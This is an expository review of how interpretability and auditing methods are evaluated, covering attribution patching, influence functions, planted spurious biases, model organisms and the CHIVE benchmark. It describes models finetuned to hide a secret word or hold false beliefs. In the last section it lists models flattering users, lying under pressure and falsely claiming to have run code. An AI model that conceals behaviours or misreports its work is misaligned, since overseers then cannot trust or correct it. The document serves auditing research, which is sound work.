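In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether longer training, which improves reconstruction, also makes the texts more useful to auditors. They used Qwen3-8B and tasks with known answers. Some tasks involve identifying facts about a document's author that the model has picked up but can't reliably report, such as the author's native language or when a book was written. In another task, the model answers a mathematics problem immediately, and a judge checks whether the text mentions a method the model could plausibly have used.

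The texts contain useful information. Qwen3-8B guessed the authors' traits more accurately from texts about its own activations than from the documents themselves, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Averaged over 12 training runs, every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. The scores for historical period and mathematical method then fell, although the reconstructions kept improving until training ended at round 500. Other scores, such as the one for finding a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, rose for most of the training.

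Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser gives space in its text to whatever helps the reconstructor most, which may not be what an auditor needs. In the extreme case, it could copy out the passage. A variant that read the activations at 12 neighbouring positions came closer to this, repeating an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

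A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the passage, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the variant itself. An explanation could therefore get most of a good score by copying the end of the passage, without describing the model's internal state. The copying didn't noticeably lower this variant's results on most of the auditing tasks, so it is a possible problem that hasn't yet been shown to do much harm.

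Longer training also didn't improve results on a task in which the text should reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. That would fit with other evidence that tools for reading activations don't improve predictions of a model's behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing had more success rewarding accuracy directly. For 50 extra rounds at the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each text with the passage and several possible continuations. The verbaliser's reward rose for correct, specific claims and fell for wrong ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to most other scores. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague.

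The judge could check claims about the passage and what might come next, but not claims about the model's inner state, which it neither rewarded nor penalized. An auditor who reads in an explanation that the model is hiding something still has to confirm it by other means.

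## Which direct measurement should count as the truth?

Researchers usually confirm a claim about a network by changing something and measuring the effect. But even an exact measurement settles nothing until someone has chosen the question, and reasonable choices can lead to very different answers. This already happens with the toy model f = max(a, b) + 0.5c and the input (1, 0.9, 1):

| Method | a | b | c |
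|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

None of these numbers is an approximation, and none contains a mistake.

### Three correct answers about one model

Since a is larger than b, a small rise in a raises the output by the same amount, and a small rise in b has no effect. A small rise in c raises the output by half that rise. Multiplying these rates, the gradients, by the feature values gives the first row. Occlusion gives a only 0.1 because, once a is removed, b is the larger value at 0.9.

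Shapley values come from switching the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. There are six orders, but c adds 0.5 in every one, and for a and b it matters only which of them comes first. If a comes first, it adds 1 and b then adds nothing. If b comes first, it adds 0.9 and a adds the remaining 0.1. Each case covers three of the six orders, so

a = (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55
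b = (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45

Suppose a controller acts on the higher of two thermometer readings, a and b, and a is currently slightly higher. An engineer deciding which thermometer to calibrate more carefully needs the gradient, because when errors are small, only the errors in a currently affect the output. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if one thermometer failed needs occlusion, which shows that the output would barely change. Shapley values are a sensible way to divide credit between the thermometers' two suppliers, since either thermometer alone would produce nearly the same output.

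On this input the plain gradient equals gradient times input, but the two can rank features in opposite orders, as they did for f = 3x₁ + x₂. Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a *local* attribution and gradient times input a *global* one. A local attribution would show an investor where to put the next dollar, while a global one would show how much each existing investment contributes to the final capital. They think people usually want a global explanation.

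Occlusion is also global, and they show that it too is an average of gradients. If b stays at 0.9 while a rises from 0 to 1, the gradient for a is 0 until a reaches 0.9 and 1 after that. The average is 0.1, which is the occlusion score. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at a = 1.

Their proof about Sensitivity-n covers five methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. These all pass for every n only when the model behaves linearly, in which case they agree with one another. In a linear model, feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ whatever the other features are, so the result doesn't depend on where one takes the gradient or which other features are missing. Shapley values, which the proof doesn't cover, also equal wᵢxᵢ for the same reason.

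The proof is about the five methods together, and a single method can pass on other models. For f = x₁² + x₂² and the input (1, 2), occlusion gives 1 and 4, which add up correctly for every set of features. Gradient times input gives 2 and 8 instead, because the output curves as each feature changes. On the toy model, occlusion and Shapley values disagree because a and b can substitute for each other.

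Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They seem right when nobody has said what the attribution is for. But once the engineer has asked what happens if the first thermometer fails, the correct answer is 0.1, not 0.55.

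Anyone who uses Shapley values must still decide what it means for a feature to be missing. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays have both a timestamp and a tag, the other half have neither, and the network outputs 1 when there is a timestamp and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.5, so when an X-ray has both marks, they share the remaining 0.5 as credit. One option is to fill in a missing feature from randomly chosen X-rays, which gives the timestamp 0.5 and the tag 0. The other is to average over real X-rays that match the features still present. Every X-ray with a tag also has a timestamp, so the tag alone now predicts an output of 1, and each mark gets 0.25. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only when the features are independent. The first is better for finding out what the network uses, because the second credits a tag that the network ignores.

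### Patching one component at a time

Inside a language model, the usual direct measurement is activation patching. To measure a single component, the tester repeats the run on the original, or clean, prompt with only that component's activation taken from the contrasting run:

effect of a component = (score of the clean run with that activation replaced) − (score of the clean run)

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) measure a component's importance by patching it and taking the size of its average effect on a score, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", across many pairs of prompts. Each component needs its own run, and the language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

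*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (contrasting activation − clean activation) × (gradient of the score)

It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two activations.

This can go badly wrong in the toy model. Suppose *a* is a component and the contrasting input is (0.2, 0.3, 0), which gives an output of 0.3.

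| Patch | Exact effect | Estimate from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting a into the clean run | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Clean a into the contrasting run | +0.7 | 0 |

The estimate is eight times too large in one direction and misses the effect entirely in the other. The exact effects also differ greatly between the two directions, even though the component and the pair of inputs are the same. Kramár and colleagues measure in the first direction but accept that the second is equally valid.

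They found two common reasons why the estimate misses important components. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes, so its gradient is nearly zero even if a large change would move it a lot. A component can also have opposite effects through different paths. Suppose it adds 10 directly and takes away 9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the estimate overstates the 9 by 10%, the total comes out as 0.1 instead.

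Their improved version recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It also repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which stops opposite effects from cancelling. They check the highest-ranked components with exact patching, then patch random groups of the others to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

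### How closely the estimates match

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimates with exact effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been.

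Even so, when they used the estimates to find circuits on three tasks, they did better on average than ACDC, which relies on exact patching. Finding a circuit only requires sorting connections into those that belong and those that don't, so the estimated sizes can be wrong. They also used a different standard, comparing the results with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, which they acknowledge are imperfect.

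The shortcut also fails when the score is the KL divergence from the model's original output. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't go lower, so its gradient is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific scores.

Agreement can also vary widely between similar models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, such as by changing "left" to "right", and patched a selection of layers. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5.

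They patched clean activations into the altered run, the reverse of what Syed and colleagues did, so the two studies' results are hard to compare. But the patching direction can't explain the gap between the two robot models, because it was the same for both. In several layers of π0.5, reversing a direction word in the instruction had a strong negative effect, while the gradient estimate was about zero. Leaving out those instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097. Testing the shortcut on GR00T alone would have given a researcher good reason to trust it, even though it was unreliable on π0.5.

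### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to the patched component itself. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes, then

exact effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

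Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which takes one more backward pass. They also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a *reliability score*, where a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

They tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they measured the error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. The correction reduced the error in 13 combinations. On the names task with Llama-3.1, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when they split the patch into five small steps and corrected each one. In the remaining case, the names task with the small model Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. The correction helped much less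 when models had to recall facts, where errors of 32% to 64% remained even with five steps.

The reliability score is more useful for choosing which estimates to recheck than for deciding which to believe. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score also depends on the network being smooth. In the toy model, the gradient for a jumps from 1 to 0 when a falls below b, and the second derivative is zero on either side. The correction therefore adds nothing, and an estimate that is eight times too large gets a reliability score of 0, the best possible. Five steps would give −0.16, much closer to the true −0.1. Most language models use smooth functions, so this extreme case should be uncommon in them.

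Four months later, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) took a more empirical approach. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the method measures a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and shifts all the other estimates by that amount. This reduced the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates.

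The error in a component's estimated effect also tends to recur from one prompt to the next, so measuring the effect exactly on a few prompts gives a rough correction for its estimated average over many. On a fact-recall task, this correction cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79%, without exact measurements on the prompts being analysed. It takes a few thousand prompts to justify the computation used for the measurements. Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate effects for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

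### Retraining without one example

Some explanations concern training data instead of inputs or components. Finding out directly how much one training example contributed to an output means training the network again without it. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the finished network:

influence of example z on query q = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

g_z and g_q are the gradients of the loss (the network's error) on the example z and on the query, with respect to the network's parameters. H now describes the curvature of the average training loss. H⁻¹g_z, divided by the number of examples, estimates how the parameters would shift without z, and multiplying that shift by g_q gives the estimated change in the loss on the query.

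For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ learns the average of 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average of ½(θ − z)², so θ = 3. Without the 6 it would learn 1.5, a change of −1.5. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so with three numbers the estimated change is −3/3 = −1. The estimate gets closer with more numbers, and with a thousand it would be off by 0.1%.

The formula is harder to apply to neural networks because it assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. The size of H is also a problem. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, H would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so every practical method has to approximate it.

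Retraining is also an unreliable standard, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting points behave differently, which can hide the effect of a single example. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes much of the apparent error in influence functions to this randomness. Averaging over repeated training runs reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so 50 runs reduce it about sevenfold.

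Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, did this kind of averaging on a small scale. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different randomly chosen passage each time. They did this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and the same order of data.

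For each of 487 queries, they ranked the 50 passages by measured effect and compared this ranking with each method's estimates. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for their method, LoRIF, which stores gradients in compressed form, and 0.365 for an earlier method, LoGRA. The margins of error, about 0.012 each, come from resampling the queries, so they don't include any remaining training noise. It is also unclear how high a perfect method would score, though comparing the effects measured with 25 of the seeds to those measured with the other 25 would give an idea.

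### Retraining on half the data

The *linear datamodeling score* avoids some of the noise by removing many examples at once. Researchers train networks on random subsets of the data, each often containing half of it. For each subset, they predict the network's output by adding up the attributions of the examples in the subset. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained networks' outputs.

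The linear datamodeling score is less noisy than retraining without one example, but it also measures something different. Suppose the training data state the same fact in two places. Removing either statement changes little, so retraining without one example gives both almost no credit, much as occlusion does with a and b. Random halves of the data sometimes omit both statements, so a method gets a higher linear datamodeling score if it gives each some credit. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of removing single examples could therefore score badly.

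### Training examples with the right content

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose a third target, whether the examples with the highest influence contain what the model learned. They removed every sentence with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), from a training set. They trained one GPT-2-style model on all the data and another on the filtered data, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these questions, a good method should give the highest influence to the removed sentences.

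They ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. In the largest model they trained on general text, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property for test sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives. For facts linking two names, such as Paris and France, the highest figure was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten for facts contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both.

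The sentences without the property may still have taught the model something. "The boy hurt his knee" could help it learn "The boy hurt himself", because both depend on matching a pronoun to a boy. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues, who removed influential sentences of this indirect kind and found that this lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. A low percentage therefore doesn't prove that the influence scores are wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed for each model.

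A high percentage doesn't prove much either. For reflexives, a keyword search found sentences with the property 100% of the time, far more often than any influence function. But the search doesn't use the network, so it would return the same sentences even if the network had learned nothing.

### Why an imperfect target is still useful

An imperfect target can still expose a bad approximation, as long as researchers state what the target is. Li and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score of 0.01 for a method that looks for training passages the network represents similarly to the query, and 0.06 for one that multiplies gradients while ignoring H. LoGRA scored 0.31 and LoRIF 0.34. EK-FAC, which approximates H more closely but is much slower, scored 0.39. Even someone who doubts that retraining on random halves is the right test can conclude that the first two methods predict its results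 poorly.

Hong and colleagues found further support in small networks that classify handwritten digits, where better approximations of H consistently produced better influence scores. More accurate approximations would not have helped if the target were only noise.

This defence is weaker when two methods score almost the same. LoRIF leads LoGRA by only about 0.03 on both the linear datamodeling score and the test with 2,550 runs. For each of ten queries, Li and colleagues removed the quarter of a full training corpus that each method ranked highest. The network's predictions were slightly worse after removing LoRIF's choices than after removing LoGRA's. When they removed only the top 128 passages, they could not tell which method was better.

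## Do results on planted biases hold for biases nobody planted?

Researchers who plant a bias know what an explanation ought to reveal, but an engineer given a finished network usually doesn't. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who must approve a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, and nobody has told her to look for one.

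### Signals that nobody suspects

To test whether explanations would help her, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming dog breeds. In each biased training set, they added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

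They then checked that each network had learned to use the signal. They took pictures without it that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many changed:

spurious score = (pictures the network moves to the marked class once the signal is added) / (pictures tested)

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of teenagers' hands makes the network label 90 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A network counted as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. This check addresses Zhou and colleagues' objection to earlier tests, because a network that did not use the tag could not get a high score.

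They compared attribution maps using three measures of visual similarity, each of which equals 1 for identical maps. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | The two maps | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The biased network's map of a picture with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | The method can confirm a signal that the user suspects |
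| Cause for concern | The biased and normal networks' maps of a picture without the signal | Nothing in the map would alert the user |
| False alarm | The biased and normal networks' maps of a picture with the signal | The map may suggest a bias that the normal network does not have |

On the hand X-rays with the tag, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.65 and 0.67 for the known signal, so their maps highlighted the tag. Their false-alarm scores were between 0.51 and 0.55, because the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. Guided backpropagation had the best score for the known signal, 0.81, and the worst for false alarms, 0.68, as expected of a method whose maps hardly depend on the network. Although the experimenters knew exactly where to look for the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35 on any task involving it.

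The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the first three methods they were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity, so the biased network's maps did look different from the normal network's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown signal, which is plausible because the engineer has no normal network to compare with. But two normal networks that started from different random weights might also produce maps that differ this much. Without scores for such a pair, a score of 0.37 is only weak evidence that the bias changed the maps.

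Other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. Concept activation vectors exposed the tag and the stripes, though not the blur, when the experimenters tested for those concepts. When the experimenters tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the biased network from the normal one. Influence functions rank training examples, and a common check on the ranking is to count how many of the top examples belong to the same class as the test picture. Biased networks did better than normal ones on this check, so it could have reassured the engineer about a defective network.

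Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, who saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with explanations. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half the groups were told that the network might rely on a spurious signal. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Biased network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Biased network, warning |
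|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept vectors tended to reject the biased network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and the concept vectors lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. They seem to have made people hesitate, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the network. About half of the participants had trained a model before and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

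### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) gave a partial reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. On pictures of simple shapes, a made-up method whose maps were pure noise scored 0.965 for the known signal, while an ideal method scored 1.000.

They replaced the similarity scores with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained network is biased. For each signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. This design supplies the comparison that the cause-for-concern score lacks, because the classifier has to find a difference that holds across many pairs of networks.

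On flat shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with integrated gradients and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. On coloured three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time with integrated gradients, even for pictures that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class it marked. People looking at the maps for those pictures would see no obvious sign of a bias.

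So the explanations can contain information about a bias that their readers miss. The engineer still couldn't use the classifier, because it was trained on 70 networks with the same bias it had to detect. Anyone who can train 70 such networks already knows what the signal is. To help her, a classifier would have to learn from some biases and then detect a different one, on pictures more complicated than these shapes.

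### Traces of narrow training

Investigators of language models seem to have done better, sometimes finding behaviours in auditing games that nobody had described to them. But the training that plants a behaviour can also change the model in other ways, and a tool may be detecting those changes instead of the behaviour.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 finetuned models. Finetuning is further training of a finished model, here on a narrow set of examples. Some models had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad medical advice or to keep a word secret.

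The method needs the model from both before and after finetuning. Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations in a middle layer from the finetuned model's, then averaged the differences over the passages. They translated the average difference into words. They also added it to the finetuned model's activations while it generated text, which exaggerates whatever the difference represents.

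One model had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers that never mentioned cats. Its difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When researchers added the difference while the model was writing, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced "cozy cat coffee". A model with false beliefs about baking answered the same request with something like a cake recipe.

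An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had these results and could ask five questions, and for 82% when it had the results alone. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favoring cakes whatever it is reading. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activations that lay along the difference with the original model's values. All three then predicted the finetuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary text better, as expected if favoring cakes had helped on the finetuning documents and hurt on ordinary text.

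Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. In one small Llama model, the traces fell to the level of an untouched model, although the Llama model also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones. A bias that a model picks up during broad training would probably not show up in text about something else.

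### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

If the traces come from the training method, two models trained by different methods to behave the same way should differ in how easy they are to interpret. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026. They planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

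They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six used finetuning on example conversations, on documents, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they mixed the behaviour into the data from an earlier training stage and reran that stage, which is closer to how a model might acquire a bias by accident. With two small base models and some repeats, this gave 61 models.

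AuditBench also varied the training method, but a model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to catch for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that versions of the same behaviour appeared about equally often on prompts meant to bring it out. Every version came within 6 percentage points of the one with the behaviour mixed into earlier training, except the baking models trained on documents, which fell slightly short. On unrelated prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

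The 61 models then served as teachers for 96 further variants, each made by training a fresh model with a different architecture on a teacher's answers. An investigator using an activation oracle named the behaviour 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for these variants. The figure was 5.6% for variants whose teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the variants pick up the behaviour without the accompanying style because they see only the teacher's ordinary-looking answers, not its odd training data.

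Mixing the behaviour into earlier training also tended to make it hard to read. Few other patterns held. The ranking of training methods varied by behaviour and sometimes by base model. Adding unrelated data lowered the activation oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adding unrelated data reliably weakened the traces. For the submarine habit, just generating the training data differently changed the results.

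These models have about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The spread in the results matters more, because it shows that a tool that succeeds on one set of planted behaviours could fail on the same behaviours planted by another method. Nobody knows which method produces models most like those with accidental biases, and a planted bias is not more realistic just because it is harder to read. The strongest results also generally came from comparing a model with its original version, but many real models have no obvious earlier version.

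Training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of these models in *How to train your model organism*. The logit lens showed words related to the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and their ability to chat (0.61). Two of the baking models showed their planted behaviour equally often, about 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and the lens revealed less about that model.

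With only 19 models, these correlations don't prove that the damage caused the difference, but they suggest that planted biases aren't always unrealistically easy to detect. Some are easy because of the traces, and others are hard because the model is damaged. A bias acquired in ordinary training may have neither problem.

### Behaviours found in ordinary use

The more direct approach is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did this in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) with a four-step procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

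1. A language model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and gives 30 answers to each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, the model gives 30 new answers and another model applies the fixed question to them.
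4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and weakly supported investigations are dropped.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters are named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

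The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic. Nobody had trained it to do this or would have known to test for it.

Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each edit into a claim that it would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest. Editing the parameter names changed the frequency from 87% to 3%, so that claim is true. The investigator thought even the false claims were worth testing, so they are not obviously implausible.

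They also removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims that did not hold up when another agent made the same edit, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 claims. Keeping all the claims did not change the conclusions.

The test measures simulatability. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three kinds had helped in earlier work on planted behaviours.

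The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors:

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
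| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's predictions, and two clearly made Gemini's worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. Making more tool calls or showing the predictor more of the activations didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's instructions and settings, but the tools still didn't help.

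### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will make no difference". As a result, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

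The text was sometimes useful. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. It reached no conclusion at first. It then correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect, because none of the texts mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't.

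In another conversation, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's texts mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these texts, the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and wrongly predicted that changing the default would not matter. Without the texts, it had correctly predicted that the change would matter.

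In both conversations, the texts described what Gemma was representing, not what caused its answer. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge look for texts that explicitly stated the causal link, and it found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictor's estimate from the conversation alone improved the score by just 0.001, because the predictor already had most of the information they hinted at.

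This suggests a reason why planted behaviours are different. A model that has learned to keep the word "smile" secret may represent smiling when nothing in the prompt concerns it, and an investigator can notice that this is out of place. The names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so finding them in Gemma's activations would be unsurprising and would not show that they caused the mistake.

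But the two kinds of test also give the agent different tasks. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover an unknown behaviour. In CHIVE, it is told the behaviour and a possible cause, and only has to judge whether the cause is real. A tool that is good at suggesting ideas but bad at choosing between them could therefore help in an auditing game and not in CHIVE, even if both used planted behaviours.

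Karvonen and colleagues doubt that tools such as natural-language autoencoders are needed to suggest causes of a model's behaviour. They took four cases from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which an autoencoder had suggested a cause, including a model that answered English questions in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This is a fair challenge to those four examples, but somebody had already noticed each behaviour, so it doesn't show that a model could guess a bias nobody has noticed.

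The experiment has other limits, most of which its authors point out. They gave the predictor read-only access because editing the prompt would run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and changing the activations would come close to doing so. This rules out steering and activation patching, the usual ways to test whether an activation causes anything. Nobody knows the highest score possible from reading activations alone, because some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

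CHIVE also covers only causes that a clean edit to the prompt can isolate. An engineer with access to the model doesn't need a tool for those, since she can make the edit herself. Tools would be most valuable for questions such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. No edit can remove that suspicion and leave everything else unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. The failure is some evidence, but a suspicion that the prompt never mentions is more like the secret word than the parameter names, so the tools might do better at detecting it.

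### Training a model to report on itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. After training on thousands of claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation. Qwen apparently didn't do this by looking inside itself, because a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen did equally well. The same was true with the two models' roles swapped.

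*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a different result from November. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role as an observer that answers questions about what the model has just done. They tested it on behaviour they had not trained into the model, such as flattering users, giving false answers under pressure and claiming to have run code. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read only the conversation and 0.796 for an activation oracle. The oracle's result fits CHIVE's finding that reading activations adds little to reading the conversation, although the outside model's greater ability may explain some of its lead over the oracle.

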